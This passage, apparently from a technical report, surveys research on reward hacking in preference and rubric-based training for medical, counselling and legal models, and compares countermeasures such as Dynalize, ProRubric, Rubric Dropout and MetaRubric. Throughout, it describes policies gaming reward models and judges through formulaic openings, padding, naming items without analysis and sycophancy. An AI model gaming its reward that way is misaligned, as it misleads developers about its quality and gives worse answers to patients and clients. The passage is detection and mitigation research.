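Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how fast the reward model's faults reduce that rate. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, quality peaks when picking the best of about 1,400 answers (d = 2.5) and falls when picking from more. The best-of-16 trial in the previous section corresponds to a d of only about 1.4, so a reward model can pass it and still make answers worse later.

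Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range that the reward model learned from. Random noise in the scores doesn't explain it. If noise and true quality vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really 1 point better on average, so noise halves the gain but never turns it into a loss.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. At seven minutes each, 2,000 comparisons would take experts about 230 hours, although today's stronger base models may need fewer comparisons. The experiment leaves out labeling errors because it defines the large model's output as correct. If human experts share a bias, quality may fall even if the reward model predicts their choices perfectly.

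According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), DPO and similar methods follow the same curve, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the best achievable quality depends on the amount of preference data. They derive that the largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

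√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds ln M, moving further from the starting policy adds risk without adding benefit. Under this formula, doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 4%.

The experiments support slow growth, but a formula using ln M fits almost as well as one using its square root. The experiments also used 300 comparisons per question, far more than an expert panel would make, and involved no human labels or actual policy training.

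### Length, tone and agreement with the user

Training can exploit a reward model's preference for a particular style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. They compared the choices of four reward models with the majority choice of three people, mostly lay raters.

The reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. They also tended to favour padded answers. They favoured agreeing with the user about as much as people did, but language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

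Some of these biases start as small imbalances in the training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. Overall, the five features were linked much more strongly to the reward models' choices than to people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreeing with the user and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed both the biases and the partial repair.

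The study did not test the effect of a confident tone. Preference models did poorly on RubricBench, but the worse answers there are often longer or better formatted as well as more confident, so the effect of confidence alone is unclear.

Evidence on whether expert raters reduce these biases is indirect. Experts can probably reduce the bias toward agreeing with the user, because the trained raters in the study of emotional support noticed endorsements that most lay raters missed, though the two trained raters often disagreed with each other about endorsement. Experts can also reject a confident falsehood if they know the facts or take time to check. They seem less able to reduce the biases toward length and formulaic wording, since an expert who compares two replies may reasonably prefer the fuller one each time.

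### A counselling model trained on psychologists' preferences

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a study from the health company Sword Health, shows how reward hacking happens in an expert field. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to write a counsellor's next reply, using a reward model that had learned from about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' annotations.

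In MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, one language model plays the patient for ten turns and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6 on five criteria. When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward kept rising.

The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. A psychologist would have no reason to mark down a single such reply, but the reward model scores each reply separately, so it can't detect that most replies start the same way. Replies also became longer, and many combined several questions or offered a menu of options. In a second experiment, on creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic".

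Most people would miss this kind of failure if they read only a single reply. It affects some qualities far more than others. In the table, "end" is the average over steps 150 to 200, and Dynalize is the researchers' proposed countermeasure.

| MindEval criterion | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, end | Dynalize, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
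| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Natural, unformulaic communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

About half of the overall decline comes from the communication criterion. Clinical accuracy fell by only 0.12 points.

### How Dynalize works

Dynalize keeps the reward model but subtracts points for faults that appear during training:

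training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties that the reply triggers

Suppose one reply scores 1.2 but triggers two penalties totalling 1.0, while another scores 0.9 and triggers none. The first reply's score falls to 0.2, so training now favours the second.

A language model called the proposer writes the penalties, and a list called the buffer holds the active ones. The process works as follows:

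1. Every five training steps, the proposer reads 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 groups. It also sees their scores and whether each reply scored above its group's average.
2. It looks for a fault that the higher-scoring replies share and describes it as a negative criterion, such as asking two or more separate questions in one turn. The fault must appear in at least two groups.
3. A second check discards any proposal that an active penalty already covers. At most one new penalty enters the buffer each time.
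4. A smaller language model checks every new reply against all the penalties in the buffer.
5. A penalty leaves the buffer when none of the sampled replies triggers it.

The proposer runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training. In the counselling run it produced 20 penalties. Rare faults disappeared within a few steps, while common ones continued at a low rate. By the end, replies from the policy trained without penalties averaged more than four of these faults, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize.

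### What Dynalize achieved

With Dynalize, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, a drop of 0.12 points compared with 0.32 without it. On the creative writing benchmark, the final score was 60.5 out of 100 with Dynalize and 54.8 without it.

The reward model barely distinguished between the two counselling policies. Their replies scored an average of 0.92 with Dynalize and 1.00 without. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.08 means experts would prefer the higher-scoring reply only 52% of the time.

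These benchmark scores are a proxy for real quality. Baldo and colleagues report no ratings of the trained policies by psychologists or patients, and they compare only one counselling run of each kind. The penalties also target formulaic replies, which directly lower scores on MindEval's communication criterion. That criterion accounts for half of Dynalize's final advantage. The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark. However, the gaps were at least as large with two other judges, and Dynalize scored higher on all five criteria.

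Some of the penalties are debatable. One applies when a reply restates what the person said for three or more sentences before asking a question, but counsellors often restate things to show they have understood. A psychologist could review 20 short descriptions in an afternoon, so a clinical project has little reason to leave this decision to a language model.

Dynalize is also unlikely to find rare errors. If one reply in a thousand contains an invented dose, the chance that the error appears in two groups of the same sample at any point in 200 steps is about 2%, so the factual checks from the earlier sections are still necessary.

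Baldo and colleagues tested whether longer conversations would solve the problem, since the reward model could then take the policy's earlier replies as input. The policy generated up to four replies to a simulated patient, but the benchmark score again rose and then fell.

They also tried to repair the reward model by building about 15,000 new pairs from replies written during training. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. Retraining on the old and new pairs together changed the reward model's test accuracy from 78.48% to 78.61%. Training against the retrained model led to the same rise and fall, and the proposer found mostly different faults.

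Patching the known faults was therefore not enough, and test accuracy did not reveal this. But the new pairs contained no new judgements from psychologists. The old reward model had helped choose the preferred replies, so faults that nobody had listed could carry over into the new data. New comparisons by psychologists might have worked better.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to exploit a fixed reward model and another to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. A model trained to exploit a reward for code also became more sycophantic, although nothing rewarded this directly. Developers should therefore also watch for faults that their reward doesn't seem to encourage.

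### Staying close to the starting model

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

KL divergence can also stay small when the effect on users is large. If one reply in a thousand opened with "Okay" before training, raising the share to 60% would require a KL divergence of only about 3.5, while the rule from Aouad and colleagues allows roughly 10 with 30,000 comparisons. Training could therefore introduce this habit, or change "10 mg" to "100 mg" in a few answers, and stay well within the limit. A penalty is a sensible precaution when expert comparisons are scarce, but it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

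### Several reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes scoring each answer with several reward models, so that a mistake by one has less influence. The way the scores are combined can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose three models give one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and give another answer 0.6 each. The first answer has the higher average (0.63), but the second has the higher minimum. Using the minimum is more cautious because one low score is enough to lower the result.

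Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds of training gave little benefit over using the latest one. Combining them helped more when the reward models were larger, especially when the researchers used the lowest score any of them gave. Even the larger ones were very small, with 160 million parameters rather than 70 million.

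An ensemble can only correct errors on which its members differ. If all of them learned from the same psychologists that fuller replies are better, they will all give high scores to replies that are too long. Running several models also takes more compute at every training step.

### Stopping on an outside measure

Developers can also stop training when a measure outside the reward begins to fall. In the counselling run without penalties, choosing the best checkpoint would have given a MindEval score of 3.69 instead of 3.37. Stopping early is simple and works with any reward, but it gives up any improvement that longer training could bring. Dynalize's final score of 3.80 was higher than the 3.69 peak.

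A measure used to detect reward hacking needs to be independent of the reward and sensitive to the qualities that matter. An automatic benchmark can run every few steps, while experts compare answers from a few checkpoints with those of the starting policy. Making 100 blind comparisons at each of five checkpoints would take about 58 hours at seven minutes per comparison. The margin of error at each checkpoint would be about 10 percentage points, so the comparisons would reveal a large decline but not a small one.

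Experts should look at high-scoring answers in particular. Wolf and colleagues found that average scores could hide growing differences between the reward model's scores and those of the model that stood in for people.

### Fresh expert labels on current answers

Collecting new comparisons of the policy's current answers addresses the cause of the problem, because the reward model learns from the kind of answer it has to score. Gao and colleagues predicted that spreading the same amount of training over k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add an amount proportional to ln k to the true reward, so going from two rounds to four would help as much as going from one to two.

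Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, a larger reward model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. Three choices mattered:

- **Data:** Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse seen in the first round, even though the amount of data was the same. Fresh labels therefore help even without more data.
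- **Starting point:** Restarting the policy from its original version each time was the most reliable approach. Policies that had already exploited a reward model were hard to repair with further training.
- **Number of rounds:** Improvements flattened after three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after four.

The simulated labels were perfectly consistent, so achieving the same effect with real experts may take more comparisons. At seven minutes per comparison, 1,000 comparisons take about 117 hours per round. A project with a limited budget should therefore save some expert time for comparing answers that the policy generates during training, instead of spending it all on the first reward model.

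### Why a reward model can't refresh itself

Replacing the experts in later rounds with the reward model's own verdicts is risky, because a fixed judge can become less reliable as the model it judges changes. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, tested this with an image generator that judges its own pictures. When they kept the judge fixed, the correlation between its judgements and the rankings of three independent scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed.

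They then updated the judge on the generator's current pictures, using labels from the judge itself, and repeated this for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Each update restored some agreement, but agreement declined again within every round, and its peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

The likely reason is that the judge's own labels contain no outside evidence about its mistakes. In one example, a prompt asked for a white truck and the generator drew a van. If the judge labels the picture correct, the update reinforces the mistake. The generator then produces more such pictures, which lead to more wrong labels in the next round. Similarly, a legal reward model that overlooks invented cases would label answers citing them as good, and training on those labels would reinforce the error.

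The problem was worse when the judge shared trainable parameters with the generator, because training the generator then changed the judge too. On a fixed set of good and bad pictures, the chance that the judge ranked a good one above a bad one fell from about 81% to 63%.

Chen and Pan improved the results by fixing the judge after a short warm-up and having the independent models score one picture in 16. This worked better than having a comparable external judge score every picture. At that rate, however, the counselling run would have required scores for 6,400 replies, too many for most expert panels. A text project would probably need a separate automatic judge to score the replies, with experts checking a smaller sample of its verdicts on current answers.

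## Reward hacking of rubric judges during training

A policy can exploit a judge that credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet. It can also exploit a rubric that omits something important, because then even a perfect judge may give a poor answer a high score. Suppose a rubric for chest pain includes the criterion "tells the patient to call an ambulance and not to drive". If the judge accepts an answer that only mentions the ambulance, the judge has made an error. If an answer gives both instructions but puts them after two pages of other advice, the judge is right to credit the criterion, and the problem is that the rubric has no criterion against burying urgent instructions.

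### A weak judge and a strong one

In the Scale AI study *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own generated rubric. For each subject, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in another, and kept all other training settings the same.

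A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers only to measure progress. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. The researchers then looked at the criteria that the training judge had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier and now marked as met:

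exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%. If even one panel model accepts that criterion, the rate is 0%, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, about two thirds of the new medical points came from criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise when trained against the weak medical judge.

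Part of the rise may be harmless, because once a policy stops improving, more of its new credits come from verdicts that change by chance. But the policy's HealthBench score also fell. Under the weak judge, it rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450. Under the strong judge, the policy scored 31.6 at step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as closely as the panel members did. Its macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, was 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members and 76.3 for the weak judge. However, the answers in this test came from older GPT-4 models. No expert checked whether the credits that the panel rejected during training were wrong, and each setup had only one training run.

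### Three kinds of wrong credit

The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four main runs. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples below are illustrations.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a daily maximum, and the answer gives only the dose |
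| The judge treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why the patient should stop ibuprofen, and the answer only says to stop |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires a two-year deadline, and the answer says that deadlines apply |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. The judges' instructions already told them to fail a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, so a stricter prompt is unlikely to be enough. Splitting compound criteria, as the section on written criteria recommends, prevents the first kind of error.

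In *MetaRubric* (October 2026), Fan and Yoon examine what they call vacuous credit, where a judge marks a criterion as met although the required content is missing altogether. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

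The researchers took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the credited criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited in the intact answers, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 95.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The judges responded to the missing content, but far too weakly. If some deletions left traces of the required content, the true rates of credit for absent content would be lower.

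A judge that wrongly credits one rubric item can reverse the direction of a GRPO update. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the first omits a question that the rubric requires, worth 0.3. If the judge credits the question anyway, the first answer scores 0.8 and the mean rises to 0.65. Training then makes the worst answer more likely and the other three less likely.

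### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubrics. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The program then calculates how probable the policy finds the same answers with and without the rubric:

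gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes these answers more likely. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it, the gap should move towards 0. If the gap stops closing or widens again, the policy has probably stopped improving.

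In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it was no help in deciding when to stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak instead of the training score's peak would have raised the panel's score by less than two points. The gap is therefore more useful for showing that further training is wasted than for finding a much better checkpoint.

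The gap can't measure what the rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy's behaviour with how the same policy behaves when following that rubric. With the strong judges, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, although the answers had become worse in ways the rubrics did not measure.

### When the rubric omits what matters

To study the second fault, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the policy trained under the strong medical judge. When the panel models had the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

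| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These ratings somewhat favoured the original model because the judges were instructed to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The size of the effect also depends on the questions. On HealthBench questions, the trained policy's overall rating was only 0.24 points lower, and a majority of the panel preferred the original in about 57% of the pairs with a clear winner.

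A likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Less than 9% went to criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid something. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the figure for the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

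Answers that met more of the content criteria also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met. Penalizing the number of false claims would therefore address a problem that penalizing their share might miss. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether a more balanced rubric would prevent the decline.

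### Naming items without analysing them

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the ByteDance study from September 2026, tested what a medical rubric can reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring the change in reward on a 100-point scale. It compared the usual weighted sum with its own method, ProRubric (described in the section on written criteria), which groups related criteria and voids a group if a stated failure occurs.

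| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Names a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Names only the general topic | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Recommends a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Deletes the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Rewords the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming one extra item raised the score about eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowered it. An answer could therefore drop its most important recommendation, mention another diagnosis and still get a higher score. Developers can run this test before training, as with the edited pairs in the section on testing.

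The researchers then used the weighted sum to train a separate policy in each of four fields. A judge scored the answers for appropriateness on four general criteria, such as whether they dealt with the main request first and included only useful material. The score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

Medicine is probably affected most because its rubrics reward both naming an item without discussing it and adding unrequested detail. In medicine, adding relevant but unrequested material earned 22.7 points, and merely naming an item earned about a third as much. In science, many criteria require a derivation, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. Science answers became less appropriate mainly because the policy added real but unnecessary material. Rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria in science and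 27 to 32 in the other fields, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric. The experiment did not include law.

ProRubric forms two to five groups per rubric. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, even if everything else in that group is correct.

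With ProRubric, the drop in medicine was 15.6 points instead of 28.9. The policy still fell below the untrained model because the reward adds up the groups, so extra material can earn points. Adding a mild KL penalty raised ProRubric's score on the separate physician-written criteria described earlier from 36.8 to 48.0, compared with 54.1 before training. With the penalty, the policy also kept almost half of its gain in rubric coverage. Halving the maximum answer length under the weighted sum had little effect.

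### Missing criteria or faulty addition?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to what rubrics omit, while the ByteDance study attributes it to the way the reward adds up the criteria. The ByteDance results support both explanations. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, as in the earlier section, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Keeping the sum but adding one general criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised the score from 26.0 to 34.2.

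Using ProRubric and the general criterion together gave 43.1, more than either alone. The criterion closely resembles what the test measures, so its benefit may be overstated. But it takes only a sentence to write, and rubric coverage did not fall, so a developer can reasonably try it before redesigning the whole rubric.

### Omitting criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes another change that adds little compute. Each training step randomly leaves out 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. The judge scores all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A habit such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary then earns the points for "well organised" only some of the time.

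Leaving out criteria adds noise but doesn't change which answers training favours on average. The noise is greatest when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts more than it slows broad improvement, but they present this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored its answers on two benchmarks. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

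| Benchmark | Training | Highest score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half omitted | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | All criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About half omitted | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Random omission slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with omission, especially on ResearchQA. Omission is therefore most useful when a developer can't measure quality often enough to find the peak. Omitting 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse score on HealthBench-Hard late in training than omitting none. A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most also did worse than ordinary training.

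Omitting criteria has less effect when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward a clear structure and the program omits each half the time, all three are absent in only about one training step in eight. Omitting near-duplicates together further improved scores late in training.

Criteria for dangerous errors should never be left out. In the earlier example of the patient on warfarin, omitting the ibuprofen criterion would raise the dangerous answer's score to 1.0 and lower the safe answer's to 0.56. Yang and colleagues did not test exempting such criteria, but a gate that applies at every step would exempt them.

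### Repairing rubrics before training

Developers can also look for loopholes before the policy finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have a language model attack a generated rubric and then repair it. The same model plays every role in the process except that of the usual judge:

1. The attacker writes a poor answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion.
2. The usual judge checks whether the answer really gets full marks, and the model, acting as a quality judge, confirms that it has a serious defect.
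3. The model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the poor answer now loses points and a separate review by the model finds that the other valid criteria remain intact.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and ends early if several rounds pass without an accepted revision. In one simple loophole, a rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also placed Paris in Asia received full marks until the repair added a check for that error.

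The repaired rubrics picked the better answer in 77.1% of pairs, averaged over nine sets of questions. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt scored 70.1%, and the best competing method scored 74.0%. Rubrics that the model improved using ordinary answers instead of adversarial ones scored 72.8%, so the adversarial answers account for much of the gain. In training, the method gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

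The pairs cover general knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding, chat and safety, so they provide little evidence about medicine or law. In those fields, the attacker might write a subtle error that the quality judge doesn't detect, and the loophole would remain. Experts could contribute plausible wrong answers they have seen in practice and check the proposed repairs.

### Rewriting rubrics during training

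A repaired rubric may still miss failures that appear only after the policy has changed. To support this concern, Mahmoud and colleagues cite *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on research reports that uses evolving rubrics. Dynalize addresses the same problem by adding penalties to a preference model's score during training.

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, changes both the rubric and how the judge gives credit. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores from 0 to 1: whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the permitted evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three, so an answer that scores 0.9 for meeting the requirement but 0 for content earns nothing on that criterion.

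At the end of each training stage, the method gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that keep essential criteria above optional ones. It also rewrites vague criteria, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A new wording must bring the judge's verdicts closer to a reference panel's and pass a check that the requirement hasn't changed.

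Fan and Yoon tested the trained policies on PubMedQA, a set of research questions with expert-labelled answers, so the result doesn't depend on a rubric judge. Three small models trained with MetaRubric were 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points more accurate than the same models trained with ordinary GRPO. But other training algorithms came within two points of MetaRubric on all three models, so ordinary GRPO was a weak comparison.

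With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric scored 13.0 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, and keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered it by 3.2. When the researchers started a new run with the final rubric, the policy scored only 9.0. This suggests that the timing of the rubric changes matters, although the researchers ran each setup only once.

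The method changed 45% of the HealthBench criteria, which physicians had written. Small wording changes can alter a clinical requirement, so a medical project should have a physician approve them. Revising criteria because a guideline has changed is a different task, since the requirement itself must change.

### How the countermeasures compare

The effects below come from different tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

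| Countermeasure | Measured effect | Evidence from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Final HealthBench score of 31.6 instead of 27.7 | Experts' verdicts on other models' answers |
| Grouped criteria (ProRubric) | Appropriateness of 36.8 instead of 26.0 on physicians' criteria | Physicians' verdicts, used to check the judge |
| Random omission | Late score up 1.9 points in medicine and 7.0 in science (8B model) | Physician-written criteria in the medical test |
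| Repair before training (RubricArmor) | 77.1% of pairs correct instead of 74.0% | No medical or legal experts in the tests described |
| Rewriting during training (MetaRubric) | PubMedQA accuracy up 6.0 to 20.4 points | Expert-labelled answers on PubMedQA |

A stronger judge is the natural first step because it directly reduces wrongly awarded credit. It also limited the damage from incomplete rubrics. Overall medical quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. But a stronger judge usually costs more to run and can't supply criteria missing from the rubric.

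In these comparisons, language models judge the trained policies' open-ended medical answers, and the choice of judge can change the conclusion. Two models compared ProRubric's answers with the untrained model's without seeing a rubric. One chose the untrained model's answer in 33% of decided pairs, and the other chose it in 80%.

A small expert check during training would provide better evidence. At a few checkpoints, a physician or lawyer could review 100 newly credited criteria and mark which ones the answers really meet. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise in wrong credits from 39% to 65%. The expert should also read some of the highest-scoring answers without the rubric, because checking individual criteria won't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

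## Updating the reward when standards change

On 28 June 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 40-year-old precedent under which federal courts accepted a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means. A memo telling a client that the court would defer to the agency was good advice in May 2024 but bad advice by July, and a reward built before the ruling would still score it highly.

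### Where a reward holds the standard

A reward can hold a standard in three places, and updating each one takes different work.

| Where the standard is | What an update takes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a reward model | Finding and relabelling old pairs, then retraining | Old pairs that nobody found still count |
| Text of a rubric or rule document | Editing the text | The judge follows what it learned in training instead |
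| Retrieved sources | Replacing or marking documents | The search returns an old document |

Many projects use more than one of these. A legal project might have a reward model from 2023, a rubric that gives points for citing *Chevron*, and a document collection with a 2020 textbook on administrative law. All three would need correcting. The judge model was also trained on decades of text that treats *Chevron* as good law, and developers can't edit what it learned from that text. Liu and colleagues list long-term maintenance among the costs of using reward models.

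### Why adding new labels is not enough

Suppose a project has 150 preference pairs in which lawyers preferred an answer that relies on deference over one that says judges decide for themselves. After the ruling against deference, lawyers label 50 new pairs and prefer the second answer every time. If nothing in the input separates old pairs from new ones, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the model's predicted preference rate matches the rate across all 200 pairs. The model then predicts that lawyers prefer the second answer 25% of the time and scores it about 1.1 points below the first, so training with this reward still favours the first answer.

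| What the developer does | Pairs for the old answer | Pairs for the new answer | New answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 50 new pairs | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| Adds 450 new pairs | 150 | 450 | 75% |
| Adds 50 and withdraws 120 old pairs | 30 | 50 | 63% |
| Adds 50 and withdraws all the old pairs | 0 | 50 | close to 100% |
| Adds 50 and reverses all the old labels | 0 | 200 | close to 100% |

At seven minutes each, 450 new comparisons would take more than 50 hours, and the reward model's output would still be uncertain. Withdrawing the old pairs takes much less work, but the third row shows that the search must be thorough. Alternatively, the date could go in the input, so that the old pairs apply only to questions about the past. The model would then have to learn how the date affects the answer, which language models do poorly without further help.

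### Reward models that read the rules

Some reward models and classifiers take the rules as text, so developers can change the standard without retraining. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads a written principle, a question and several answers, reasons about them, then scores and ranks the answers. They started from Qwen3-8B and trained it on about 4,000 rankings covering 150 principles, such as preferring clear language without jargon.

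They tested it on 50 other principles with 1,002 rankings. Four language models produced the reference rankings, and two people approved each one.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
| Three ordinary reward models | 63.0% to 71.4% |
| RewardAnything trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |

The last row suggests that reading the principle adds about 14 points. The model still scores well above 50% without it, probably because some answers are better under almost any principle. Turning off the written reasoning lowered accuracy to 73.9%, but producing that reasoning takes more computing time than outputting only a number. Principles that set clear priorities and structured rules worked best.

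Yu and colleagues also trained a policy using 2,000 prompts and one written principle about unsafe requests, with no preference pairs. The policy still refused harmful requests but offered alternatives more often, and it wrongly refused slightly fewer safe ones. A written rule can therefore steer both a reward model and a policy. But the principles in the study cover logic, content, structure, tone and style, so the results don't show whether the model would accept a legal rule that contradicts what it learned in training.

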